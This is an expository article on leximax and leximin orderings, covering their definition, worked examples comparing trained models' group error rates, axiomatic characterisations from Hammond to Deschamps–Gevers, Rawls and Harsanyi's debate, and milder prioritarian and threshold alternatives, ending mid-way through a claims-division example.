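# Leximax orderings: choosing models and allocations by the worst-off, then the next worst-off

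## How the leximax ordering compares two loss vectors

The leximax ordering ranks options that impose different losses on different people or groups. It compares the largest loss under each option, and the option where that loss is smaller ranks higher. If the largest losses are equal, it compares the second-largest, then the third-largest, and stops at the first difference. The options can be trained models, divisions of a good among claimants or routes for traffic through a network, as long as each one gives a list of losses on a common scale.

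That list is the *loss vector*. It has one number for each group or person, and smaller numbers are better. In machine learning the number is usually a group's average loss, and if the loss counts mistakes, this average is the group's error rate. A classifier that gets 30% of cases wrong in the first group, 30% in the second and 10% in the third has the loss vector (0.30, 0.30, 0.10). The *sorted loss vector* lists the same numbers from largest to smallest. It keeps repeated values but doesn't record which loss belongs to whom, so a classifier with losses (0.10, 0.30, 0.30) has the same sorted loss vector as the first one.

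The older and simpler *minimax criterion* is to choose the option whose largest loss is smallest, so only the first entry of the sorted loss vector matters. The leximax ordering also compares later entries, but only when options tie on all the earlier ones.

In symbols, take a loss vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and write its sorted entries as $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge x_{(n)}$. Then $x$ is strictly better than $y$ in the leximax ordering if there is a rank $k$ such that

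$$x_{(j)} = y_{(j)} \ \text{ for every } j < k, \qquad x_{(k)} < y_{(k)}.$$

*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) defines the ordering this way for players' costs in a game. Any two loss vectors are comparable, and they tie only if their sorted versions are identical. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024), which works with utilities, calls tied vectors equivalent. An available option is *leximax-optimal* if no other available option is strictly better.

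### Three models and three groups

Suppose a developer has trained three models and measured each one's loss on the same three groups.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sorted loss vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.30, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.233 |
| M2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.233 |
| M3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (0.35, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.150 |

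The minimax criterion rules out M3, whose largest loss is 0.35, and leaves M1 and M2 tied at 0.30. The leximax ordering breaks the tie by comparing their second-largest losses, which are 0.30 for M1 and 0.20 for M2, so M2 is leximax-optimal. Minimizing the average loss would select M3 instead.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, adopt the rule to break ties like the one between M1 and M2. They point out that with more than two groups, many models can share the smallest possible largest error and still treat the remaining groups very differently. Earlier work had settled such ties by overall accuracy, which would not help here if the groups are equally large, since M1 and M2 have the same average. Diana and colleagues question why concern for the disadvantaged should stop once a single group's error is fixed, and they define their "lexifair" model by elimination.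 They first find the smallest achievable largest error, $\gamma_1$, and keep only the models that achieve it. Among those, they find the smallest achievable second-largest error, $\gamma_2$, again keep only the models that achieve it, and continue down to the last group. In the example, $\gamma_1 = 0.30$ removes M3 and $\gamma_2 = 0.20$ removes M1. Stopping after the first round gives minimax fairness. When every round is exact, the remaining models are precisely the leximax-optimal ones, as Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* for the mirror-image rule on utilities. The usual sequential method for computing an optimum follows the same steps.

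Choosing M2 over M3 lowers group 1's loss by 0.05 and raises the losses of groups 2 and 3 by 0.15 each. Leximax would still choose M2 if M3 reduced both of those groups' losses to zero, because the comparison ends at the first rank and depends only on the direction of the difference there, not its size. Whether this trade-off is acceptable is a moral question, familiar from the debate over John Rawls's theory of justice, and the definition does not settle it.

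### What a leximax optimum guarantees

Every leximax-optimal option is also minimax-optimal, because leximax compares the largest losses first and would prefer any option whose largest loss was smaller. The converse is false, since M1 is minimax-optimal but not leximax-optimal.

A leximax-optimal option is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no available option is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. If there were such an option, its sorted losses would be no larger at any rank and smaller at one or more, so it would win at the first rank where the two differed. The minimax criterion does not guarantee Pareto efficiency, as Radunović and Le Boudec (2006) stress for its utility version in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*. Suppose the example included a fourth model with losses (0.30, 0.30, 0.30). It would be worse than M2 for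 two groups and better for none, yet both models would minimize the largest loss. Leximax would rank M2 above the fourth model even though the fourth model's losses are equal, so it does not value equality for its own sake. Raising a group's loss to match another's never improves an option's place in the ordering.

Much of the rule's appeal comes from a third property, about trade-offs. People often put it as follows: at a leximax optimum, you cannot help one group without hurting another that is worse off. That is close to true, but the theorem is about ranks. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, prove it for utilities, and with the signs reversed it reads:

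> An option $a$ is leximax-optimal if and only if, whenever another option $b$ has a smaller loss at some rank $i$ ($b_{(i)} < a_{(i)}$), $b$ has a larger loss at an earlier rank $j < i$ ($b_{(j)} > a_{(j)}$).

If another option has a smaller loss than a leximax-optimal option at some rank, it must have a larger loss at a rank nearer the top. To prove this, let $a$ be leximax-optimal and let $b$ have the smaller loss at rank $i$. The sorted vectors differ at rank $i$, so the first rank where they differ is $i$ or earlier. At that first rank $a$ must have the smaller loss, or $b$ would beat it. Since $b$ has the smaller loss at $i$, the first difference must come before $i$. Conversely, any option $a$ with this trade-off property is leximax-optimal. To see this, compare $a$ with any $b$ whose sorted losses are different. If $b$ had the smaller loss at the first rank where they differ, the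 property would require $b$ to have a larger loss at an earlier rank, but the two agree at every earlier rank. So $a$ has the smaller loss at the first difference and beats $b$.

Henzinger and colleagues add, informally, that helping any particular group would mean hurting a worse-off one. This is not literally true in the example. Replacing M2 with M1 lowers group 3's loss from 0.20 to 0.10 and hurts only group 2, whose loss under M2 was also 0.20. "At least as badly off" would be accurate for this pair of models.

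Even the weaker wording can fail when the options are few and separate. In an example adapted from Radunović and Le Boudec's counterexample for utilities, option A gives two groups the losses (0.10, 0.30) and option B gives them (0.30, 0.20). The sorted vectors are (0.30, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.20), so A is leximax-optimal. Yet switching to B would help group 2, the worse-off group under A, and hurt only group 1, the better-off. The theorem about ranks still holds, because B has no smaller loss at any rank. The weaker wording fails because the groups trade places under B, and the ordering does not depend on which group occupies each rank.

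The version about named groups does hold when the set of available loss vectors is convex (any weighted average of two available vectors is also available) and compact (the set is bounded and includes its own boundary). Radunović and Le Boudec show that such a set always contains a vector at which lowering any component requires raising another that is already at least as large, and that this vector is the unique leximax optimum. The pair A and B shows why averaging matters. If the chooser may flip a fair coin between them, the expected losses are (0.20, 0.25), which beats A outright, so A is no longer optimal and the awkward case disappears. Someone who wants to justify a choice to the groups should therefore check whether the available set meets these conditions. Telling group 2 that its loss could fall only at the expense of someone at least as badly off is a fair answer when it does,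 but may be false when choosing from a short list.

### One rule under several names, and several rules under one

Writers on welfare and fair division mostly work with utilities, where larger is better, and call the rule *leximin*. It prefers the option whose smallest utility is larger and, if those tie, compares the next smallest. Negating every loss turns the largest loss into the smallest utility, so leximin on utilities and leximax on losses are the same rule. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with the utility vectors (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1), which become (2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 6) and (1, 7, 8) when sorted in ascending order. The third vector is eliminated first because its smallest utility is 1, while the other two tie at 2. The first then wins because its second-smallest utility is 4 and the second vector's is 3. They call the winner a "lexicographic maximum".

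"Leximax" is also used for the utility version. Henzinger and colleagues use it as short for "lexicographically maximal" and note that others say leximin. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) likewise pairs "leximax" with "maximin", the utility form of the minimax criterion. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues list further synonyms in a footnote to *Leximin Approximation* (2023), including "lexicographic min-max", "lexicographic max-ordering" and "max-min fairness". Radunović and Le Boudec, however, call an allocation max-min fair if it has the trade-off property for named groups, which is more than leximin requires on sets that are not convex.

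In decision theory, "leximax" can mean a different rule. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) uses the word for a rule that compares the points in favour of two options, starting with the most important and moving to lesser ones only on a tie. Under this rule more is better, and the best component is compared first. Between the utility vectors (9, 1) and (5, 5), a best-first rule of this kind picks (9, 1) and leximin picks (5, 5). Some economists use "antileximax" for a rule that compares the utilities of the best-off first and prefers the *smaller*. Its arithmetic is the same as that of the leximax ordering on losses, but applied to utilities it favours reducing the utility of whoever has most. A reader can usually tell which rule an author means by checking whether large numbers are good or bad and which end of the sorted list is compared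 first.

Leximax can also be confused with ordinary lexicographic optimisation, in which the chooser ranks the objectives in advance, for example safety before profit. The first comparison is then always on the same objective, however well or badly it is doing. The leximax ordering gives no group fixed priority, so its first comparison may be between group 1's loss under one model and group 3's loss under another. The two methods can therefore choose different models. If the developer in the example gave fixed priority to group 1, then group 2, then group 3, M2 would win. With group 1 first and group 3 second, M1 would win, and with either group 2 or group 3 first, M3 would win. The name "leximax" is sometimes used for both methods. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* describes a method by McElfresh and Dickerson for kidney exchange, the matching of patients who have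 willing but incompatible donors. It includes a "leximax" step that maximises the utility of the first party on a list fixed beforehand, then the second, and so on.

### Where the rule is in use

Network engineering was among the first fields to apply the rule. Radunović and Le Boudec illustrate it with two senders whose own links carry at most 7 and 3 units and who share a further link that carries 8. The second sender can get no more than 3, so the fair allocation gives it 3 and gives the first the remaining 5. Equal shares would have limited both to 3. In fair division, *Fairly Wired* (2025) seeks leximin-optimal ways of sharing out electricity. Cooperative game theory uses the ordering to define the *nucleolus*, a way of dividing joint earnings. Each possible coalition has a complaint, which is the amount by which what it could earn alone exceeds its members' combined share, and the nucleolus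 is the division whose complaints rank best in the leximax ordering. Harks and colleagues use the ordering in a proof about games in which each player's cost is that of the highest-cost facility the player uses. They show that whenever a coalition changes its strategies to the benefit of all its members, the sorted vector of costs moves down in the ordering. In a finite game this cannot continue forever, so some arrangement exists that no coalition wants to leave. In machine learning the rule is mainly a standard of fairness between groups. Diana and colleagues apply it to prediction error, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies it to each group's relative improvement, to separate predictors with the same worst case. Many methods in that field, however, compare only the worst case. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes one for language models, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate model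 of each group's preferences and then trains the language model to raise the score of the lowest-scoring group. This is the max-min rule, which ranks two language models equally if they tie on the lowest score, regardless of the other groups' scores.

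## Whether to give the worst-off absolute priority

Leximax would choose M2 over M3 no matter how little the worst-off group gained or how much the other groups lost. John Rawls's theory of justice is the best-known defence of anything close to this absolute priority, and economists later derived the full rule from a few conditions on social choice. Writers in both literatures count benefits rather than losses, so their version of the rule is leximin.

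### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, looks for the principles that free and rational people would agree on as equals if they did not know their own class, talents or plans. He argues that they would put equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the *difference principle*, a rule for economic inequality, third. As *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* restates it, inequalities in wealth, income and position must improve the life situation of the least advantaged group, and ideally maximise it.

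That leaves open what to do when the worst-off fare equally well under two arrangements. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Rawls took this up a year later as the "lexical difference principle". He mostly kept to the simpler version, and he expected the lexical one to matter rarely because he thought a society could usually turn a large benefit to the better-off into some benefit for the worst-off too.

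Rawls's principle differs from a rule for choosing models in what it measures and what it ranks. It measures *primary goods*, things anyone needs whatever their aims, such as income and wealth, not satisfaction. It ranks designs for society's basic structure, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Rawls wrote in 1974 that he did not intend the maximin criterion for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

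Rawls also took the "least advantaged" to be a group rather than the single worst-off person. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most writers equate the difference principle with leximin, whereas Rawls called it a "limited aggregative principle". He suggested that the group include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less income and wealth than the average unskilled worker. Gains and losses within the group may offset one another, and only the group as a whole has absolute priority over everyone else. A developer who cites Rawls to justify choosing M2 is therefore extending his view in several ways, and needs an argument that does not depend on his authority.

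### Four conditions on a ranking

The economists' argument begins with a ranking of utility vectors $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, with one number per person. Write $u \succeq v$ for "$u$ is at least as good as $v$", $u \succ v$ for "better" and $u \sim v$ for "equally good". The ranking must compare any two vectors and must be transitive. Four conditions do most of the work:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who has which utility. If $v$ is a reordering of $u$, then $u \sim v$.
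- *Strong Pareto*: if $u_i \ge v_i$ for everyone, then $u \succeq v$. If in addition $u_j > v_j$ for someone, then $u \succ v$.
- *Separability*: people who fare the same under both options have no influence on the ranking. If $u$ and $v$ agree outside some set of people, replacing the shared values there with any other shared values leaves the ranking of the two as it was.
- *Hammond equity*: if two options differ only for $i$ and $j$, and $i$ is the worse-off of the two under both, then the option that is better for $i$ is at least as good. In symbols, if $v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j$ and $u_k = v_k$ for everyone else, then $u \succeq v$.

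Leximin and the utilitarian rule of maximising the sum both satisfy the first three conditions, so they disagree over the fourth, Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. It resembles the much milder Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines with the same inequalities plus the requirement $u_i + u_j = v_i + v_j$, so that $j$ gives up exactly what $i$ receives. Hammond equity has no such requirement, so it ranks (1.01, 1.02) at least as high as (1, 100), although the second person loses almost 99 and the first gains only 0.01. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) call this controversial because nothing limits how much $j$ may lose for each unit that $i$ gains.

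### From two people to any number

Anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity already imply leximin when there are two people. By anonymity each vector is as good as its sorted version, so let $u_1 \le u_2$ and $v_1 \le v_2$, and suppose $u_1 > v_1$. If $u_2 \ge v_2$, then $u$ is better by strong Pareto. If $u_2 < v_2$, Hammond equity gives only that $u$ is at least as good as $v$. To show that $u$ is better, pick a number $t$ between $v_1$ and $u_1$. Since $v_1 < t < u_2 < v_2$, Hammond equity gives $(t, u_2) \succeq v$. Strong Pareto gives $u \succ (t, u_2)$, because the first person gains and the second is unaffected. By transitivity $u \succ v$.

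With $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 100)$, the intermediate vector could be $(2, 4)$, which is at least as good as $(1, 100)$ and worse than $(3, 4)$. In the remaining case, $u_1 = v_1$, the option with the larger second entry is better by strong Pareto, and the options tie if the second entries are also equal, so the ordering is exactly leximin.

The same device works for $n$ people, one loser at a time. Sort both vectors and let $k$ be the first rank where they differ, with $u_k > v_k$. Start from $v$. For each higher-ranked person who has more in $v$ than in $u$, cut that person's utility to the level in $u$ and raise person $k$'s by a sliver, always staying below $u_k$. Hammond equity covers each step, since it changes only two people and helps the worse-off one. When no such person is left, everyone has at most what $u$ gives them and person $k$ has less, so strong Pareto ranks $u$ strictly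 higher. Going from (1, 9, 9, 9) to (2, 3, 3, 3), for example, the chain runs

$$(1,9,9,9) \preceq (1.25,3,9,9) \preceq (1.5,3,3,9) \preceq (1.75,3,3,3) \prec (2,3,3,3).$$

Hammond proved the general result in 1976. As Bosmans and Ooghe state it, leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, reached a more general conclusion. If a choice rule is equitable whenever only two people have a stake, and its ranking of two options depends only on welfare under those options, then it is equitable in the same sense for any number of people. This holds whether "equitable" means the lexical difference principle or a weaker standard of impartiality. The result is a strong argument for anyone sure about two-person cases, but it also shows how much those cases commit one to. No step in the chain above trades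 one person's welfare against that of three others, but by the end three people have lost 6 each and one has gained 1.

The chain has a link for every loser, so it never ends if infinitely many people lose, as might happen when the population includes all future generations. Much of the 2026 work on these axioms concerns that setting. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* studies rankings of infinite utility sequences under Hammond equity and under *strong equity*, which requires a strict preference given the same premises. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (2026) leaves open how to separate rankings that meet one of these conditions from rankings that meet the other, and describes the questions as apparently difficult. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) uses no equity axiom. Its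 numerical measure of welfare stays the same when finitely many generations are reordered, and rises whenever no generation loses and every generation after some date gains. These difficulties do not arise when a choice affects finitely many groups.

### What has to be comparable between people

Hammond equity requires knowing whether $i$ is worse off than $j$, but not whether $i$ gains more than $j$ loses. The same is true of leximin as a whole. Applying the same strictly increasing function $\varphi$ to every utility, for example by taking logarithms of positive numbers, does not change the leximin ranking. Such a function preserves the order of the entries, including ties, so the first difference between the sorted vectors keeps the same rank and direction.

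Rescaling can change the ranking by sums. In a 2002 example by d'Aspremont and Gevers, three people have (1, 2, 8.5) under one option and (4, 4, 4) under another. The sums are 11.5 and 12, so the second option wins. If the scale changes so that 8.5 becomes 10 while 1, 2 and 4 stay fixed, the first sum rises to 13 and the first option wins. Leximin chooses (4, 4, 4) in both cases.

Leximin's ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if everyone's utilities are rescaled in the same way. Between (2, 5) and (4, 3), leximin picks the second because its lowest utility is 3 rather than 2. Dividing only the second person's utilities by ten turns the options into (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.3), and leximin then picks the first. When leximin compares groups, the common rescaling must also apply to each group's final figure, such as its average loss. Rescaling individual losses before averaging can change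 the order of the averages, so the choice of what to measure for each group still matters.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, turned this difference into a characterisation of both rules. They kept anonymity, strong Pareto and Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two. Then they varied which rescalings must leave the ranking alone. If each person's utilities may shift by a separate constant, levels mean nothing between people but gains and losses still do, and the only surviving rule is the sum. If the ranking must survive every common increasing rescaling, only levels mean anything. Adding separability then leaves two rules, leximin and its mirror image, which always favours the best-off first. (These authors call the mirror image "leximax". It is not the leximax ordering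 of losses.) Any condition that excludes the mirror image leaves leximin alone.

The reason such weak-looking conditions lead to an extreme lies in one step of their proof. Consider two conflicts:

- (3, 4) against (1, 100), where the worse-off person stands to gain 2 and the other to lose 96;
- (99, 99.5) against (1, 100), where the worse-off person stands to gain 98 and the other to lose 0.5.

An increasing function can map 1, 3, 4 and 100 to 1, 99, 99.5 and 100. A ranking that is unaffected by common rescalings must therefore order (3, 4) and (1, 100) the same way as (99, 99.5) and (1, 100), so it must favor the worse-off person in all such conflicts or in none. It can't treat them all as ties either. If (3, 4) tied with (1, 100), so would (2, 4), and then (3, 4) would tie with (2, 4), which violates strong Pareto. Absolute priority comes from ignoring the sizes of gains and losses, and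 concern for the worse-off only determines which of the two extremes to choose.

An invariance condition that ignores the sizes of differences is a weak reason to adopt leximin when those sizes are meaningful. Error rates share a scale, so a developer who knows that M2 raises the error rate by 0.15 for each of two groups and lowers it by 0.05 for a third has no need to discard that knowledge. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, cites a related criticism by Morreau and Weymark that such a condition drastically restricts the form of the rule, as well as recording what observers can compare.

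Deschamps and Gevers, in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), allowed both kinds of comparison. They required only that the ranking stay the same when everyone's utility changes from $u_i$ to $a + b u_i$, with the same $a$ and the same $b > 0$ for all. With at least three people, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability then leave only leximin, its mirror image, and rankings that follow the sum whenever the sums differ. Sakamoto's short proof uses the rate of exchange between two people's utilities, roughly as follows. Suppose a gain of one unit to the worse-off of two people is worth a loss of $r$ units to the better-off. A bystander whom the choice does not affect starts above both people, then moves between them and then below them. The two people therefore hold ranks 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. Separability requires the choice between the options to stay the same throughout,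 so $r$ is the same for every pair of ranks. One unit at rank 1 is then worth $r$ units at rank 3 directly, and $r \times r$ by way of rank 2. So $r = r^2$, which leaves $r = 1$ (the sum), $r = 0$ (best-off first) and an infinite $r$ (leximin).

All the results in this table assume anonymity and strong Pareto.

| What the ranking may compare between people | Further condition | What remains |
|---|---|---|
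| Nothing | None | No ranking, because the conditions conflict |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | None | The utilitarian sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Separability | Leximin or its mirror image |
| Levels, gains and losses | Separability, three or more people | Leximin, its mirror image, or the sum with ties left open |

A condition favouring at least one equalising transfer is enough to exclude the mirror image from the last row. Sakamoto states that this condition leaves only leximin, but that seems too strong, because a rule that ranks by the sum and uses leximin only to break ties also favours such transfers and meets the other conditions. Continuity, the requirement that a small change in utilities should not reverse a clear preference, does separate leximin from the sum in that row. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, lists it among the properties that the sum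 has and leximin lacks. Under leximin, $(1 + \delta, 2)$ beats $(1, 100)$ for every positive $\delta$, but at $\delta = 0$ it loses, because the worst-off are tied and 2 is far below 100.

### Harsanyi's objection from risk

Rawls had argued from a hypothetical choice rather than from axioms like these. He held that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. He thought they would do so because they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would care little about gaining more than a secure minimum, which they might lose by gambling.

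The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it is irrational always to choose the option with the best worst case. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight might end in a fatal crash, so the rule requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought people who don't know which position they will occupy should assume an equal chance of each and maximise expected utility, which amounts to maximising average utility. They would therefore choose (1, 100), which averages 50.5, over (3, 4), which averages 3.5.

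Rawls answered that his case is special because the choice is made once, it binds people for life, and some of the alternatives could turn out intolerable. He later added an argument in *Justice as Fairness* that does not depend on attitudes to risk. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, finds that this later argument has received surprisingly little attention. The argument takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark and appeals to reciprocity, the principle that those who end up with more should not do so at the expense of those with less. Reciprocity is a good reason to reject inequalities that push some people below the benchmark, but it is less clear that it supports absolute priority for the worst-off when everyone is above it. If the equal division is (2, 2), then (3, 50) and (3.01, 4) both leave everyone better off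 than equality would, and the benchmark alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Hammond's theorem involves no chooser who faces a risk, so the flight to Chicago is not an objection to it. Other examples of Harsanyi's are objections to Hammond equity itself. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worse-off means giving the drug to the patient with cancer. Rawls could set the case aside because it is not a choice of basic structure, but someone choosing among trained models is in a position much closer to the doctor's than to a constitutional convention's.

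Harsanyi also published a positive argument for the sum in 1955. If each person ranks risky options by expected utility, if society does too, and if society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* examines Harsanyi's conclusion that concern for reducing welfare inequalities has no place in social judgements. The usual counterexample is Peter Diamond's, from 1967. One option gives a single good to the first of two people, and another uses a fair coin to decide who gets it. The expected utilities are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with equal sums, yet many people think the coin is fairer. Leximin applied to expected utilities also ranks the coin higher. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers judge examples of this kind "rather damaging for utilitarianism". Such examples count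 against a pure sum, but they do not favour leximin over the many milder rules that also rank the coin higher.

### A trifle for one against a great deal for many

The strongest objection to absolute priority in choosing models is that it ignores the size and number of the losses to other groups. Henzinger and colleagues compare a solution that gives every group a utility of 0.01 with one that gives one group 0 and every other group 1. Leximin prefers the first. With a hundred groups, ninety-nine lose 0.99 each so that one can gain 0.01.

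Rawls considered examples like this and replied that he did not intend the difference principle for such abstract possibilities. He thought that in the institutions he had in mind, prospects for the better-off and the worst-off tend to move together. A developer can't assume this about models, because the set of available models determines the trade-offs, and any set of trained models could include a less lopsided version of the choice between M2 and M3.

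Another reply is that the ninety-nine losses of 0.99 fall on separate groups, so nobody experiences their sum, and adding them up treats society as if it were one large person. But refusing to add the losses does not justify leximin's choice here, because each loser still gives up ninety-nine times what the one gainer receives. Defending the choice requires holding that raising someone from 0 to 0.01 matters more than preventing a loss of any size to someone who would otherwise be at 1. Some people may believe that when the person at 0 is below subsistence, but it is hard to believe when the gain is one percentage point of accuracy.

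Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson's 1988 characterisation of leximin also makes the rule's indifference to numbers an explicit axiom. It does not use Hammond equity, and relies partly on the condition that if two people fare the same as each other under each option, removing one of them never changes a strict preference. Under this condition, it doesn't matter whether one person or a million are in the second-worst position. d'Aspremont and Gevers find the condition debatable for social choice, but very suitable for a single decision-maker who knows nothing about how likely the possible outcomes are.

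Rejecting leximin on these grounds does not justify maximizing total welfare. Suppose two people share an income. One gets welfare $2\sqrt{x}$ from an amount $x$, while the other, who has a disability, gets only $\sqrt{x}$. Maximizing total welfare gives 80% of the income to the first person, whereas leximin gives 80% to the second. Sen's 1974 paper *Rawls versus Bentham* proves that the utilitarian rule violates his Weak Equity Axiom, which rules out giving less income to the person who is worse off at every income level. It also proves that leximin can violate an axiom that permits some trade-offs between pairs of transfers, and that some rules satisfy both axioms.

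### Whether egalitarians end up at leximin anyway

Bertil Tungodden asked in 2000 whether leximin is the only option for an egalitarian. One argument suggests that it nearly is. Suppose perfect equality at some level is better than any unequal distribution that leaves someone below that level. Take two distributions $x$ and $y$ where the worst-off person has more in $x$, and choose a level $a$ between the two minimums. Giving everyone $a$ is better than $y$, by the assumption if $y$ is unequal and by strong Pareto if $y$ is equal. By strong Pareto, $x$ is better than giving everyone $a$. So the distribution with the higher minimum is always better, and only ties on the minimum remain to be settled. Sakamoto credits Tungodden and Vallentyne with a result of this form. An egalitarian who also cares about how well people live can reject the opening assumption, because it implies that (2, 2,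 2) is better than (1.99, 100, 100). Barrett (2020) discusses the common reading of maximin as a highly egalitarian way to balance equality against efficiency, but it is hard to see how ranking (2, 2, 2) higher gives efficiency any weight.

Tungodden and Vallentyne show that Rawls's own version, which aggregates within a least advantaged group, often still gives the single worst-off person absolute priority. Let the group be everyone who is least advantaged under either $X$ or $Y$. They assume only that $X$ is more just than $Y$ if every member of the group does at least as well under $X$ and some member does better. Suppose the least advantaged are those with less than the average, and compare (1, 99, 99) with (2, 3, 4), using (1.5, 1.6, 1.6) as an intermediate step. Only the first person is below average under both (1, 99, 99) and (1.5, 1.6, 1.6). That person does better under the second,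 so the second is more just, and the other two people's losses don't count. Everyone then gains in moving to (2, 3, 4), so that is more just still. (1, 99, 99) therefore cannot be more just than (2, 3, 4) unless the ranking is cyclic. Their general theorem covers any cutoff that excludes the best-off person and rises far enough to include everybody else when the best-off get richer.

Some definitions of the worst-off avoid the theorem. A fixed cutoff, such as a decent minimum, allows trade-offs. With a cutoff of 10 and benefits counted only up to it, (1, 10, 10) scores 21 and beats (2, 9, 9), which scores 20. A cutoff tied to the level of the worst-off person also leaves room for aggregation. Rawls's suggestion of half the median avoids the theorem too, since enriching the best-off does not move the median. d'Aspremont and Gevers report a parallel result of Tungodden's. If people below some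 fraction of the *mean* get absolute priority, that priority extends to everyone and yields full leximin, but the proof fails if a percentile replaces the mean. Anyone who wants to protect a disadvantaged group without adopting leximin should therefore avoid defining that group by the average.

### Priority that is less than absolute

The milder alternatives differ in which condition they drop. *Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but not infinitely more. They maximise $\sum_i g(u_i)$ for a function $g$ that rises ever more slowly. Sakamoto notes that anonymity, strong Pareto, the Pigou–Dalton principle, continuity and separability characterise this family. It gives up invariance to rescaling, because the verdict depends on where on the scale $g$ bends. If utility is one minus the loss, M2 gives (0.70, 0.80, 0.80) and M3 gives (0.65, 0.95, 0.95).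 With $g(u) = \sqrt{u}$, M3 wins by 2.76 to 2.63. With the more sharply curved $g(u) = -1/u^{10}$, M2 wins by −54 to −78. The dispute is then about how sharply $g$ should curve, and a prioritarian can at least say how large a gain to the worst-off would justify a given loss.

*Rank-weighted* rules keep invariance to a common change of zero and unit, and drop separability instead. They add up utilities after multiplying the lowest by the largest weight, the next by a weight no larger, and so on. If the weights add to 1, such a rule ranks M2 above M3 only when the lowest rank's weight exceeds 0.75. Sakamoto defends the loss of separability with an example. If the lowest of four ranks has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, (10, 20, 90, 100) beats (8, 30, 90, 100), because the first person is worst off. If the two unaffected people's utilities are 1 and 0 instead, the ranking reverses,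 because the first person is now comparatively well off. Someone who cares about relative position will find that reasonable. *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* characterises a simple rule in this family, a weighted average of the mean utility and the lowest one.

Sakamoto's *generalised leximin* comes closer to what Rawls described. It divides the ranks into blocks, compares a weighted total for the bottom block first, and moves to the next block only if those totals are tied. If every block contains one rank, this is ordinary leximin. If the two worst-off of three groups form the bottom block with equal weights, M3 beats M2 because the two groups' losses add up to 0.40 under M3 and 0.50 under M2.

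Violet Chen and John Hooker put a limit on the price of fairness directly. Chen (2022), in *Fairness Methods in Optimization and Artificial Intelligence*, presents their rules, which combine leximin (under the name "leximax") with the utilitarian sum and which the two apply to healthcare provision and to assigning disaster shelters. The first function they maximise is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i \max(u_i - \Delta,\; u_{\min}).$$

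A group within $\Delta$ of the worst-off counts as if it had the worst-off group's utility, so its score improves only if the minimum rises or the group moves beyond the threshold. A group further ahead counts by its own utility. Further functions then determine the second-lowest utility, the third-lowest and so on. The first function is the plain sum of utilities when $\Delta = 0$ and depends only on the minimum when $\Delta$ exceeds every gap between groups.

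M3 wins when $\Delta$ is below 0.225, and M2 wins above that. In the example by Henzinger and colleagues, with a hundred groups and $\Delta = 0.5$, the option that leaves one group at 0 scores 49.5 and the alternative scores 1. The result matches leximin's only when $\Delta$ is very close to 1. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about how far ahead a group must be before its own gains count. The threshold is also in the same units as the utilities, so anyone who rescales the utilities has to reconsider it, whereas leximin never requires this.

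## Choosing the groups and the losses to compare

Before applying leximax, someone has to decide which groups get an entry in the loss vector and what each entry measures. Either decision can change which option ranks best, even among people who agree on leximax and on all the facts.

### Awards and unmet claims

A claims problem arises when people's claims on an estate add up to more than it holds, as when a bankrupt firm owes more than it owns. Suppose two people claim 100 and 300 from an estate of 200. The vector could list what each person receives or what each is still owed.

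| Division | Awards | Unmet claims |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | (100, 100) | (0, 200) |
| Proportional | (50, 150) | (50, 150) |
| Constrained equal losses | (0, 200) | (100, 100) |

Leximin over awards selects the first row, because the smaller award can't exceed 100 in any division. Leximax over unmet claims selects the last row, because the unmet claims always add up to 200 and the larger one therefore can't be below 100.

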